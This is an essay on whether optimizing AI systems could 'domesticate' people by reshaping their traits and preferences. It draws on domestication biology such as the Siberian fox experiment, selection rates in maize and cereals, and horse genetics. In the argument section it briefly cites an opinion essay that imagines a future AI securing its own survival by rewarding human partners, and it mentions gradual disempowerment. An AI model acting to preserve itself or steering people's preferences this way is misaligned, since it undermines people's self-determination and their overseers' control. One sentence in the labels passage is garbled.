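# Preserving Human Agency When Optimizing Systems Can Shape Human Traits and Preferences

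## The question and the argument from domestication

People choose, learn and form their tastes in surroundings that other people built, such as houses, schools, markets and newspapers. These surroundings now include optimizing systems, which adjust their behaviour to raise a measured score such as clicks, ratings or sales. Examples are a video feed that ranks clips by how long viewers keep watching and a shop's recommendation engine. In an AI-mediated environment, AI systems largely determine what people see, whom they meet, what help they get and what earns a reward. If such an environment rewards some traits and preferences over others for long enough, what happens to the people who live in it?

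The history of domesticated species is one place to look for an answer. Plants, animals and microbes that began living around humans have changed, some so much that they can no longer live anywhere else. Biologists disagree about whether people can be compared to these species at all, and much of the disagreement is about what the terms mean.

Selection occurs when some variants leave more copies or descendants than others because of their traits. Its strength is the difference between the average of the variants that reproduce or are copied and the average of the whole population, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) per generation or round of copying. If the plants in a field average 100 centimetres in height with a standard deviation of 10, and the farmer saves seed only from plants that average 105, the strength of selection is half a standard deviation. The direction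 of selection is which traits it acts on and which way it moves them. How much of the 5-centimetre difference appears in the next generation depends on heritability, the share of a trait's variation within a given population that is due to genetic differences passed from parents to offspring. Selection on one trait often changes another, which biologists call a correlated response. A niche is the set of conditions and resources in which a population can sustain itself. Practices and institutions also have niches. A local newspaper, for example, can lose its niche when advertisers leave.

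Human agency is the capacity to form goals, act on them and affect what happens. Self-determination is agency applied to oneself, the power of a person or group to govern how their own traits, preferences and institutions develop. A person can have agency without much self-determination. For example, someone may be very good at getting what they want from a phone but have had little say in how they came to want it. Preference shaping occurs when a system's actions cause a lasting change in what a person wants, whether or not anyone intended it.

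### Domestication without a plan

Charles Darwin equated domestication with human choice of breeding stock, which could take two forms. In methodical selection, a breeder sets out to change a breed. In unconscious selection, an owner keeps the animals he prizes and destroys the rest, without thinking about the breed. Del Savio and Mameli (2020) point out in *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* that both forms require somebody to choose which individuals reproduce.

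Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, drop that requirement. They define domestication as the evolution of a nonhuman population in response to an anthropogenic niche, meaning one made by humans. The population is domestic once it cannot sustain itself outside that niche, meaning that deaths outnumber births wherever it lives without people. They argue that control was always a poor criterion, because between 76 and 83 per cent of dogs live outside direct human control. They also provide a scale that orders populations by how much human disturbance of the local conditions they tolerate or need.

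| Category | Where the population thrives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obligate recluse | Where human disturbance is absent | Wolves in remote northern Canada |
| Human avoider | Where disturbance is rare | African wildcats on thinly peopled ranches |
| Human tolerant | Where disturbance is occasional | Coyotes that cross busier areas at night |
| Human exploiter | Where disturbance is continual, though it would persist without it | Red foxes, horses |
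| Obligate synanthrope (domestic) | Only where disturbance continues | House cats, bed bugs |

Oddly, bed bugs are domestic on this scale but horses are not, because horses maintain themselves in places without people. The scale also has an upper limit, because a population that already needs the human niche cannot evolve to need it more.

People raise nearly all chickens today for food. But according to Lord and colleagues, the spread of dry rice farming attracted red junglefowl to human settlements, and more than 500 years passed before chickens became part of human diets. On this account, their use as food cannot explain why they first lived near people. This is one interpretation of an unclear record, though. *Archaeological and molecular evidence for ancient chickens in Central Asia* (2024) describes the bird's domestication as largely unresolved, with proposed origins in Burma, India,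 Thailand and northern China.

The traditional story about cats is similar. *Genetic Study Offers New Thoughts on Cat Domestication* (Archaeology Magazine, 2025) recounts that wildcats in the Levant began hunting the rodents around farmers' grain some 10,000 years ago. The story also has cats later travelling to Europe with Neolithic farmers, which now looks wrong. *The dispersal of domestic cats from North Africa to Europe* (De Martino, De Cupere and colleagues, 2025) analysed 87 ancient and modern genomes and found no sign that domestic cats spread with those farmers. *Later than expected domestic cats arrived in Europe only 2000 years ago* (LMU) puts their arrival from North Africa several millennia later. It is uncertain whether cats became domestic in the Levant, in Egypt or elsewhere. Egyptians revered cats about 4,000 years ago, so people may have deliberately kept some cats from early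 on.

Cats are better evidence that animals can depend on people who do not control them. Lord and colleagues cite a study in which camera traps ran for 4,000 nights in a Mediterranean forest with scattered farms. Cats, including the free-living ones that nobody managed, appeared only at farms still in use.

Microbes are the clearest example of domestication without intent. People made bread and beer for thousands of years without knowing that yeast existed, so they could not have preferred one strain to another, but the strains that did better in dough and beer still spread. Some bacteria that ferment milk have since lost the genes needed to live on carbohydrates from any other source.

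### The argument

Carried over to people, the reasoning goes as follows.

1. AI systems increasingly form the niche in which people live.
2. These systems persistently favour some human traits and preferences over others.
3. People retain what the systems favour, or pass it on.
4. Pressure of this kind yields populations that fit the niche and may come to depend on it.
5. Such change can bypass people's power to govern their own development.
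6. So satisfying people's current preferences is not enough to protect their self-determination.

Premises 1 and 2 need support from measurements, but popular versions of the argument mostly assert them. Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*, an opinion essay, argues that AI is far more likely to domesticate humans than to kill them, and compares this to how humans turned wolves into loyal companions. It supports this only with analogies, such as motorways that are too useful to remove, and reports no measured change in anyone's traits. The essay also imagines a future AI that secures its own survival by rewarding human partners. The example of yeast suggests that the argument doesn't need such an AI. If premise 3 holds, it would be enough that a system raises a score and that some human responses raise the score more than others.

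In Premise 3, "retain or pass on" covers several different processes. Chickens passed on genes. People also pass on habits to children and colleagues, and a person can keep a taste acquired last year without passing it on to anyone. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025) counts only heritable change in a population as domestication, which excludes taming, training and habituation because they happen within a lifetime. By that standard, if a feed changed one generation's tastes but their children started without those changes, the generation would have undergone something closer to taming. That could still be a serious loss of self-determination for that generation, even though the population would not have been remade.

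Premise 4 joins two results that need not occur together, fit and dependence, and it says only that dependence *may* follow. (Writers on AI use "gradual disempowerment" for a related worry, that people lose influence step by step as institutions cease to need them.)

The step from 5 to 6 is easiest to see in an animal. In 1959, Soviet researchers began breeding foxes for tameness alone. A fox from that line that seeks human contact and gets it has what it wants, but its contentment is no evidence about who decided that foxes should want human contact. Similarly, if a survey found people happy with an AI-mediated environment, the result would be just as consistent with the people having changed to suit the environment as with the environment having changed to suit them.

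So the conclusion follows from the premises, but it is narrow. It leaves open whether self-determination is worth protecting if doing so makes people somewhat less content, and which influences bypass a person's judgement. Parents and friends also change preferences, and theories of autonomy differ on which influences count as bypassing judgement.

### Whether the word fits people

Lord and colleagues limit their definition to nonhuman populations, explaining, "Humans define the anthropogenic niche and cannot be more or less adapted to it." They also object that labels such as "hyperdomestic" imply judgements about who is civilized and who is degenerate. Shilton, Breski and colleagues (2020), in *Human Social Evolution*, trace such rankings back to antiquity and describe their later use as a pseudo-scientific rationale for racist and eugenic movements. Calling the users of a technology domesticated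 is likely to convey some of the same contempt.

The warning seems to me-too labels well taken; the stated reason is weaker.

The warning about contempt does not depend on the definition. The reason fails because people can shape a niche and still change in response to it. Erlandson, Zeder and colleagues agree in *Human niche construction and evolutionary theory* that the way humans remake ecosystems has profound and growing effects on the evolution of humans as well as other species. Larson, who helped write the 2025 definition, is among the signatories. Premise 1 also weakens the claim that humans define the niche, because under that premise AI systems now do part of the defining.

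Other definitions classify humans differently. Spengler and colleagues define domestication as a change in a population's heritable observable traits over time that results from interactions with humans, and they accept that this includes garden weeds, pet cats and "even yourself". They also report a stricter view from the biologist Michael Purugganan, who limits the term to organisms that evolve to benefit a domesticator or come under its control, and thinks it a mistake to apply it to humans. The domesticator need not be human, though. *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* (2020) applies the idea to two non-human species.

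A separate dispute concerns whether humans domesticated themselves long before there were computers. *Evolving around humans*, the supplement to Lord, Larson and colleagues' definition, lists nine meanings of "self-domestication", four of them used for humans. The best-known version comes from Richard Wrangham. Domesticated mammals often share traits such as docility, smaller teeth and shorter faces. Wrangham finds a human version of this cluster and attributes it to selection against aggression. In Del Savio and Mameli's summary of his account, coalitions in Pleistocene bands killed men who tried to dominate the group, and the tendency to violent outbursts declined over the generations. Wrangham concedes that nobody can calculate how common the killings were or how strong the selection was.

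Shilton and colleagues think that selection favoured emotional control rather than tameness. By emotional control they mean the capacity to restrain, adjust or work up a reaction as the social situation demands. They note that around 80 per cent of domesticated species have reduced brains, while human brains grew through most of the history of the genus *Homo* and shrank only recently. Humans can also be docile in one setting and extraordinarily violent in another, which looks more like control than tameness. Human ancestors hunted and raised children together and had no other species to submit to, so their social life was more like that of wolves than dogs.

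Genetics has not settled the matter. One study compared 742 human genes that show signs of selection with 691 from dogs, cats, horses and cattle. It found 41 genes on both lists, only five of which humans shared with several of the domesticated species. Shilton and colleagues add that the human list is open to challenge and that the method misses regulatory DNA, which may matter most. The camps also disagree less than it may seem, since Brian Hare, a leading proponent of self-domestication, also stresses self-control. *One Health, Two Species* (2025) still says that humans "may have undergone" self-domestication, and a stronger claim would be hard to justify.

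The argument about AI does not depend on whether Wrangham is right. If he is, that would show that social pressure can reshape human temperament, but over a period far longer than any AI system has existed. Even if he is wrong, people could still change through culture or learning.

Del Savio and Mameli describe another conception, political selection, that bears more directly on self-determination. In political selection, people want a certain political arrangement, such as a band without bullies, and act together to get it. Their actions change which traits become common later, through genes or through example, although nobody aims to change the gene pool. If this happened, past humans helped shape their own traits, even without foresight. Pressure from an optimizing system could have a different source, because the score it raises may reflect the desires of whoever chose the score rather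 than those of the people under pressure.

### What remains if only the test of dependence is kept

All six steps can be stated without the word "domestication". They need only one test from biology, which is whether a population, practice or institution could sustain itself if the AI-mediated environment disappeared. Some biologists think the 2025 definition amounts to little more than such a test. *Dogs. Bedbugs. Corn. They all have this one thing in common* (Brookshire, 2025) quotes the evolutionary biologist Eben Gering, who doubts the definition's usefulness because "obligate synanthrope" already had that meaning. Kathryn Lord thinks the definition is meant to make the two terms equivalent.

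It is easy to read too much into a positive result. Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, objects that a population can become dependent without evolving at all. For example, animals that nest in tree cavities come to need nest boxes once people have felled the old forest. Lord and colleagues accept the same consequence for western honey bees, which would become domestic if their native habitat vanished and they could use no other. Spengler and Oliveira (2026), in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, make a similar point about cats. As a child, Spengler often saw cats deep in the forests of upstate New York. Such sightings would be rare now that coyotes have multiplied, which means that an increase in coyotes can make cats more domestic on the 2025 scale.

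People can become dependent because they have changed or because they have lost their alternatives. If a bank closes its branches and a town's residents can get a loan only through an automated assistant, they depend on the assistant even though their traits and wishes are the same. Conversely, a recommendation system may change someone's tastes even though they could stop using it without losing anything. *What do we owe feral animals?* describes a framework by Swart that rates animals separately on their dependence on the human system and their adaptation to it. Farm animals rate high on both. Polar bears whose sea ice is melting are dependent but not adapted, while the wolves now recolonising Europe are adapted but not dependent.

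People can depend on a system without losing self-determination. City dwellers cannot feed themselves for long without electricity and lorries, and few of them regard this as subjection. Whether people keep their self-determination depends largely on whether they can change what the system rewards, or leave it. Exit here means the practical ability to leave an environment without losing what one needs to live well. It addresses the case of the bank, but it helps less once people's preferences have already changed, because they may no longer want to leave. Such people have to be protected earlier by a refuge, which is a place, time or group that stays free of the selective pressure, so that variants the pressure does not favour survive there.

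## Strength of selection: how fast domesticated species changed

According to Premise 4 of the argument, persistent pressure yields populations that fit their niche. How strong the pressure must be and how long it must last vary widely among domesticated species, though the same equation describes both fast and slow change. Soviet breeders changed the temperament of farmed foxes within a few decades by allowing only a small minority to breed. Maize took thousands of years to evolve from a wild grass, under an average pressure too weak for any farmer to notice.

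### The breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders predict the effect of one generation of selection with a short formula:

R = h² × S

S is the selection differential, the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of their population. R is the response, the difference between the offspring's average and that same population average. The term h² is heritability (the superscript is a convention, so the value is not squared). In the field described earlier, the plants averaged 100 centimetres and the seed came from plants averaging 105, so S is 5 centimetres. If heritability is 0.4, R is 2 centimetres and the next crop should average 102. The other 3 centimetres of the chosen plants' advantage came from things like better soil, which their seeds do not carry.

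Heritability in this formula includes only genetic effects that add together regardless of which other genes are present. It excludes, for example, effects that depend on how the two copies of a gene are paired, because reproduction splits the pairs and a parent cannot reliably pass such effects on.

Dividing both sides by the standard deviation gives a version that works for any trait, in which the response in standard deviations equals the strength of selection times heritability. In the same field, a strength of 0.5 gives a response of 0.2. A population may change slowly either because selection is weak or because little of the variation is heritable. If the plants were genetically identical, even very strict selection of seed would not change the trait.

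The formula predicts one generation at a time. Using it over many generations means assuming that heritability stays constant, but selection tends to lower heritability.

### Foxes bred for tameness

The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the fox experiment in Siberia in 1959, and Lyudmila Trut later led it. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) reports that Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female foxes, most of them from a commercial fur farm in Estonia, and chose breeding animals for tameness alone. The staff did not train the foxes, kept most of them in cages, and limited their contact with people, so that any change across generations would come from breeding, not handling.

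From the age of one month, each fox pup took a monthly test in which an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The experimenter tested the pup both in a cage and in an enclosure, where it could approach the person or another pup. At seven or eight months, the staff sorted the foxes into three classes. Class III foxes fled or bit, Class II foxes tolerated handling but showed no friendliness, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. By the sixth generation, the staff needed a higher class, "elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do.

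Elite pups made up 18 per cent of the tenth generation and 35 per cent of the twentieth. By 1999, after 30 to 35 generations, elite foxes were 70 to 80 per cent of the population. Their early development also changed. Ordinary farm fox pups open their eyes at 18 or 19 days and begin to fear unfamiliar things at six weeks. The selected pups opened their eyes a day earlier and showed no fear until nine weeks or later. Pups bond with people most easily after their eyes open and before this fear begins, so selection nearly doubled the bonding period.

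Trut reports that in recent years the staff had typically bred no more than 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. If tameness follows a bell curve and the breeding animals were exactly the tamest ones, the chosen males averaged about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean for males, and the chosen females about 1.4 above the mean for females. Each parent supplies half of a pup's genes, so the overall strength of selection is the average of the two, about 1.7 standard deviations.

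To estimate heritability, Trut's team crossed foxes of different temperaments, gave newborns to foster mothers and transplanted embryos between females. They attributed about 35 per cent of the variation in the foxes' defensive response to genes. Multiplying 1.7 by 0.35 gives a response of roughly 0.6 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, the average fox would be tamer than 99 per cent of the founding population after four generations.

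That figure is idealized, and the real foxes probably changed more slowly. The share of elite pups allows a rough check. If the spread of tameness stayed constant and every pup above a fixed point counted as elite, a rise from 18 to 35 per cent means that the average moved by about half a standard deviation in ten generations, or 0.05 per generation. The later rise to 70 or 80 per cent implies about 0.1 per generation. Even this may be too high, because the staff had just cut the breeding herd from 700 foxes to 100 for lack of money, and they may well have kept the tamest.

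The early generations could have changed much faster. If one pup in a hundred was elite in the sixth generation, reaching 18 per cent by the tenth would have required a shift of about 0.35 standard deviations per generation. Several things could explain a later slowdown. The staff regularly brought in foxes from commercial farms to limit inbreeding, which would have pulled the average back. The 35 per cent may also include genetic effects that parents do not reliably pass on, and it dates from the early 1960s, before most of the selection.

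A comparison described in the European Food Safety Authority's *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* suggests that the foxes became tamer because of their genes. Foxes from a line bred selectively for more than 30 generations were less fearful than ordinary Finnish farm foxes and more willing to take food from a person's hand. Crosses between the two fell in between, as one would expect if many genes each contributed a little. The comparison was small, with no more than 19 animals in any group.

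### The head start

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) show in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* that Belyaev's experiment began with foxes descended from farmed animals, although popular accounts often say that he turned wild foxes into tame ones in ten generations. The foxes' ancestors came from fur farms in eastern Canada, where the first farm opened on Prince Edward Island in 1887. In 1928 Leo Frank, a fur-trade promoter, supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian industry. Mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to offspring, supports this history, since all the lineages found in 24 foxes from the experiment were Canadian.

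Selection on those farms must have been severe at first. Most wild foxes would not breed in captivity, and females that did often ate their young, so the farmed population descended from the few that coped. Lord and colleagues found no record of anyone deliberately breeding for friendliness, but experts of the time thought that docile foxes produced more young. A photograph from 1922 shows Frank holding one of his foxes in his arms. Belyaev then picked unusually calm animals from this stock. (The main target of the 2019 paper is a separate claim, that floppy ears and patchy coats follow from selection for tameness.)

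Trut had never hidden that the founders were farm foxes, and wrote that they were already tamer than their wild relatives. The behavioural result therefore still holds despite the criticism, but it measures the speed of only the last stage of a process that had been going on for more than 70 years, in a population that already contained the variants for tameness. Biologists call this selection on standing variation. It can be very fast because it doesn't require a new mutation. Lord and colleagues cite a dog study that began with nervous founders and found a change within three generations.

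They also point out that the fox population was small and had gone through at least three founding events, each involving few animals. In small populations, variants become common or vanish by chance, which is called genetic drift. Drift could explain many of the genetic differences between the selected foxes and others. It doesn't explain the behaviour well, because the Siberian institute also bred a separate line for aggression, and each line's behaviour changed in the direction its breeders had chosen.

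Strong selection was much harder to sustain in wild otters. Trut's group caught 50, but only eight, all with weak defensive reactions, contributed to the next generation. If those eight were the calmest of the 50, the strength of selection was about 1.5, close to that on the foxes. Trut counts the otters among the animals her group domesticated, but Lord and colleagues report that few bred successfully and that the experiment was discontinued. Strong selection can therefore end a project by leaving too few parents to sustain the population. The foxes could withstand strong selection partly because the Canadian farms had already borne the early losses.

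### Maize and the slow cereals

Maize descends from teosinte, a Mexican grass with many small ears on long side branches. In *A conserved genetic architecture among populations of the maize progenitor*, Chen, Samayoa and colleagues (2021) estimated how strongly selection had acted as teosinte became maize. They collected four populations of teosinte and four of traditional maize from neighbouring sites in Mexico, bred more than 4,600 offspring of each kind and grew them side by side in Florida over two winters. They measured 16 traits.

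The breeder's equation is usually used to predict how a trait will respond to selection. Chen and colleagues used it in reverse, to estimate how strong selection had been as teosinte became maize. They divided the difference between the two plants today by an assumed 4,500 or 9,000 generations, then used the heritability they had measured to calculate the average strength of selection. The estimates ranged from 0.0003 for some traits related to flowering time and growth to 0.02 for ear traits. These values are at the low end of what biologists have measured in wild species under natural selection.

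A farmer who planted seed from every plant except the worst seven in a thousand would exert a selection strength of about 0.02. A strength of 0.0003 would require losing fewer than one plant in ten thousand. Selection this weak requires no plan, and nobody could see its result within a lifetime. Yet Chen and colleagues describe the outcome as the most dramatic change in form known between any crop and its ancestor.

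However, selection could have been very uneven and still produced this average. If heritability stayed constant, an average strength of 0.02 over 4,500 generations would have the same effect as a strength of 0.5 for 180 generations and none for the rest. The estimate therefore shows that steady weak selection would have been sufficient, but not that selection was steady. For one of the 16 traits, when the silks appear, the data were also consistent with no selection at all.

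Archaeology provides a better record of how fast domestication happened, because charred grains survive from many stages of it. Wild cereals shatter, or drop their seeds when ripe, while domesticated ones hold them until harvest. *Long and attenuated* (Fuller, 2017) describes a gradual change to non-shattering plants and larger grains over 2,000 to 4,000 years. *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants* (Fuller, Denham and colleagues, 2025) compares these crops with others that began as weeds in farmers' fields.

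| Crop and trait | Period of change | Increase | Standard deviations per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice, grain width | 5800–3700 BC | 30% | 0.0005 |
| Barley, grain breadth | 9500–6950 BC | 46% | 0.0011 |
| Einkorn wheat, grain breadth | 9725–6450 BC | 44% | 0.0012 |
| Rye (former weed), grain breadth | 1255–340 BC | 26% | 0.0022 |
| Kodo millet (former weed), grain breadth | 500–115 BC | 54% | 0.005 |

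The last column gives the response to selection, and selection itself must have been somewhat stronger. If half the variation in barley grains was heritable, for instance, its average strength was about 0.002. The 2025 paper corrects an error in the formula that had made earlier figures too high, such as the 0.0041 for einkorn in Fuller's 2017 paper. Even divided by ten, the idealized fox figure is about 50 times the rate for barley.

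Fuller and colleagues suggest that rye and kodo millet, an Indian grain, changed faster because experienced farmers deliberately took up these weeds and selected the larger grains. That is plausible, but speed alone is weak evidence of intention. The weeds had already spent centuries adapting to ploughed fields, so they may have had a head start, as the Canadian foxes did. The contrast is also less clear than the grain sizes suggest, because non-shattering spread in rice at 0.0036 standard deviations per generation, faster than the lower estimate for rye. Assuming a shorter rye episode triples its rate, but that estimate rests on only 30 grains.

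Weak selection requires a large population as well as time. Allaby, Ware and Kistler (2018), in *A re-evaluation of the domestication bottleneck from archaeogenomic evidence*, calculate the population needed for a variant that gives a plant an advantage of 1.5 per cent, a figure reported for maize. If the variant has an effect only in plants with two copies, and the plants mostly breed with other plants, the effective population must be well above 4,220 for selection to outpace drift. (The effective population is the size of an idealized population in which chance would have the same influence.) For plants that mostly fertilize themselves, a few hundred would be enough.

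Early crops seem to have met that condition. Allaby and colleagues found no sharp early loss of diversity in ancient DNA from barley, maize and sorghum. Biologists had long assumed that domestication began with a bottleneck, which would have caused such a loss, because farmers took only a small sample of wild plants into cultivation. In sorghum, diversity fell in a roughly straight line over time. Allaby and colleagues also report that selection on the cereals of the Near East probably began more than ten thousand years before domesticated forms appeared, which would mean that people were changing these plants long before they became farmers.

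### A horse gene that spread in 600 years

Horses fall between the foxes and the cereals in how fast they changed. In *Selection at the GSDMC locus in horses and its implications for human mobility*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) searched ancient and modern horse genomes for signs of selection at 266 markers tied to known traits. The earliest signal, about 5,000 years old, was at the gene ZFPM1. Mice without a working copy of this gene suffer from anxiety, according to an earlier study, *The origins and spread of domestic horses from the Western Eurasian steppes*. Selection for calmer horses may therefore have come first.

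The gene GSDMC showed a much stronger signal of selection. Intensive selection on it began about 4,750 years ago, and by about 4,150 years ago the favoured variants had become very common. In living horses, variants of this gene are associated with differences in body shape. Buehler reports in *Horses became gentle and easy to ride thanks to two gene mutations* that when researchers switched the gene off in mice, the animals grew straighter spines and stronger forelimbs. The favoured variants may have made horses better at carrying riders.

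Buehler reports that horses with the variant had 20 per cent more offspring than those without it, and ZME Science's *a single mutation made horses rideable and changed human history* puts the starting frequency at 1 per cent. These two numbers are enough to check whether 600 years is believable. If the ratio of the favoured variant to the alternative grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation, the variant goes from 1 to 99 per cent in about 50 generations, or 400 years if a horse generation lasts eight years. Real inheritance is more complicated, since each horse has two copies of the gene, but 600 years is the right order of magnitude. With the 1.5 per cent advantage from maize, the same rise would take more than 600 generations.

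Ludovic Orlando, who led the research, told Buehler that people had meant to make the variant more common. But Bronze Age breeders knew nothing of genes, so they could only have chosen horses that moved or carried weight well, and the variant would have spread with those horses.

The 600 years may also be only the fast part of a longer process. In *Horse genetics, archaeology, and the beginning of riding*, Anthony, Trautmann and Heyd (2026) argue that people managed, milked and rode horses well before 2200 BC, and that selection on both genes began centuries earlier than the modelled dates. They date the start of selection on ZFPM1 to around 3500 to 3400 BC, whereas the model gives 3010 BC. Liu and colleagues warned that the method tends to put the start of selection too late. Other archaeologists dispute that anyone rode so early. If Anthony and colleagues are right, people used horses for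 many generations before the variant at GSDMC began to spread rapidly, and this genetic change followed a change in how people lived with horses.

Liu and colleagues found that this too was selection on standing variation. The variant was rare but already present when it became useful. Had it been absent, breeders with the same preferences would have had to wait an unpredictable length of time for a mutation.

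### Existing variation, and the way back

So there is no minimum strength of selection below which a population is safe. Pressure of 0.02 or less was enough to transform maize, given thousands of generations and a large population. Small effects from a new pressure are therefore hard to dismiss, but they are also hard to extrapolate. The cereals changed because selection favored the same traits for millennia. Pressure of the same strength that reversed every few generations would have left little trace.

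The number of generations matters more than the number of years. Foxes went through 30 to 35 generations in 40 years, a period that covers about five generations of horses. (Human generations are longer still, so genetic change in people is slow by comparison.)

Variation also has to exist in the direction of selection. Chen and colleagues compared the direction in which maize evolved with the direction in which teosinte varied most. The angle between them was about 66 degrees, where 0 would mean the directions coincided and 90 that they had nothing in common. Much of teosinte's variation was therefore of little use to early farmers, and genetic links between ear traits and flowering time hindered domestication. For the variation in maize, the angle is about 80 degrees, so further change in the same direction would be even harder.

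By then, selection had used up much of the heritable variation it acts on. Average heritability across the 16 traits is 0.38 in teosinte and 0.19 in maize. For ear diameter, the trait under the strongest selection, it fell from 0.68 to 0.06. With a selection strength of 0.5, the breeder's equation predicts that ear diameter would change by 0.34 standard deviations per generation in teosinte and 0.03 in maize. The equation works the same way in either direction, so a breeder trying to return maize to narrow ears using only the variation within it would progress about a tenth as fast as the first farmers could have with the same strength of selection.

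This loss can be hard to see from the genome as a whole, because a population can keep substantial diversity overall and still have almost none left for the trait that someone wants to reverse. Maize has kept about 81 per cent of teosinte's genetic diversity, and the severe losses are concentrated in the 2 to 4 per cent of genes that selection targeted. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL in Tame and Aggressive Foxes* found that both fox lines had kept significant diversity after more than 40 generations of intense selection, although the tame line had less. The regular introduction of outside foxes probably helped.

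Teosinte, which grows near Mexican maize fields and exchanges genes with the crop, still carries variants that maize has lost, and breeders can get them from it. Horse breeders have far fewer sources. The lineage that carried the GSDMC variant replaced almost all others across Eurasia. The only other surviving lineage is Przewalski's horse, which Anthony and colleagues trace to the herds of a separate people in Kazakhstan.

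## Direction of selection: what was favoured, what came with it and what stayed

Breeders in the Siberian fox experiment selected for tameness. Some of the tame foxes also have curled tails, which nobody selected for, and the pups still come to fear unfamiliar things, though later than other farm foxes do. To predict how a selection pressure will change a population, one has to know which trait it favours, which other traits will change with it, and which will stay much the same. Looking at the finished animal or plant is a poor way to find out, because people may now value a trait that nobody selected for.

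### Large grains that nobody asked for

Lord and colleagues cite an analysis of ancient cereal grains that attributes their increase in size to competition between seedlings, rather than to early farmers sowing the biggest grains for higher yields. A large grain holds more stored food, so its seedling can grow faster and shade its neighbours in a crowded field. More of the plants from large grains then survive to harvest and supply more of next year's seed, even if the farmer takes it from the heap without looking. Rye and kodo millet may be exceptions, if Fuller and colleagues are right that farmers chose their larger grains.

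Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, widen Darwin's term "unconscious selection" to cover any heritable change that people cause without intending it. This includes the changes in the cereals, as well as a herd growing calmer over the generations because its owners keep killing the males that attack people.

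Gleeson and Wilson also describe an old experiment in which King and Donaldson bred wild grey Norway rats in captivity for 25 generations. Only six of the 20 wild-caught females bred, and nearly all of them seemed unable to suckle their young, so the researchers gave some litters to albino foster mothers. The early generations ran wildly in their cages and gnawed at the wire. Later generations were more fertile than rats in the wild and had lost their fear of people, although King wrote that nobody had tried to tame them. The rats that could breed in a cage left the most descendants, and they were probably the ones least frightened by captivity.

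Deliberate and unconscious selection can also act on the same animals at the same time. Lord and colleagues report that on Prince Edward Island, Charles Dalton bred his foxes to be jet-black, while his partner Robert Oulton preferred white-barred fur. Their aims explain the foxes' coats but not their friendliness, which probably spread because calmer foxes bred better in captivity. Because selection can favour traits that nobody aimed for, the intentions of an AI system's designers are weak evidence about premise 2 of the argument, that such systems favour some human traits over others. Testing that premise would require finding out which responses the system rewards in practice.

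### Correlated response

Selection on one trait changes another when the same genetic differences affect both. One gene may influence several traits, which biologists call pleiotropy, or two genes may lie so close together on a chromosome that offspring usually receive them as a pair, which is called linkage. The breeder's equation extends to this case:

correlated response = strength of selection × genetic correlation × √(h²₁ × h²₂)

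The result is in standard deviations of the second trait. The two heritabilities are for the selected trait and the second trait, and the genetic correlation runs from −1 to 1. If the strength of selection is 0.5 and both heritabilities are 0.4, the selected trait moves by 0.2 standard deviations in a generation. The second trait moves by 0.1 if the genetic correlation is 0.5, and does not move if the correlation is zero. If the correlation is negative, the second trait moves in the opposite direction to the selected one.

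Such correlations are hard to guess in advance. Selecting broiler chickens for fast growth also changed the anatomy of their intestines, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*. Mink bred for confidence towards people were also bolder with strange objects, new food and unfamiliar mink, and their pups opened their eyes earlier, as the tame foxes did. But in a study of more than 26,000 farm mink, the heritability of curiosity and fearfulness was only 0.19, and temperament had no effect on fertility or pelt quality.

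Some correlated changes may involve the brain. *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci* reports that breeding the chicken's wild ancestor for tameness involved genome regions that researchers also associate with domestication's effects on brain composition.

### The dispute over the domestication syndrome

Darwin noticed that domesticated animals tend to differ from their wild relatives in similar ways, often having patchy coats or floppy ears. Biologists later called this set of traits the domestication syndrome. Belyaev thought that selection for tameness alone produced the syndrome by altering the regulation of several bodily systems at once. He designed the fox experiment to test this.

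In 2014, Wilkins and colleagues proposed that selection for tameness could change coats and faces as side effects by reducing the number or movement of neural crest cells. These cells move through the early embryo and give rise to pigment cells, much of the face, parts of the teeth, and the part of the adrenal gland that releases adrenaline.

Lord and colleagues set three criteria in 2019 for counting a trait as part of the syndrome. It must appear, or become common quickly, when selection for tameness begins (onset). It must be significantly more common in the selected population (frequency). Within that population, tamer individuals must be more likely to have it (association). They applied these criteria to the published figures for the foxes.

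| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes | First recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| White spotting | 12% | 1% | Prince Edward Island farms |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Prince Edward Island farms |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Prince Edward Island farms |

The original reports gave no test of statistical significance for the first two differences, which look large but could have come from drift. Canadian farmers had also deliberately bred for white spotting. The curled tail may reflect behaviour rather than anatomy, because foxes raise their tails when they are excited, and a fox that likes people may do this more often when a person is there to record it. The selected foxes did mature sexually about a month earlier, and Lord and colleagues found no earlier record of that change. Some also had a longer breeding season, which could be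 a direct result of being less afraid, since chronic stress suppresses breeding in captivity. In an early report from the experiment, foxes that grew more fearful with age stopped breeding early in the season.

Lord and colleagues found no data on association for any of the four traits in the table. Association is also hard to test within the tame line. After enough selection, nearly every fox in the line could carry the same genes for tameness, so tameness and white patches would show little association even if those genes caused both. A better test is to cross tame and fearful animals and see whether the two traits stay together in later generations. In rats, the two traits did not stay together. Lord and colleagues report that nobody had yet examined this in the genetic mapping studies of the foxes.

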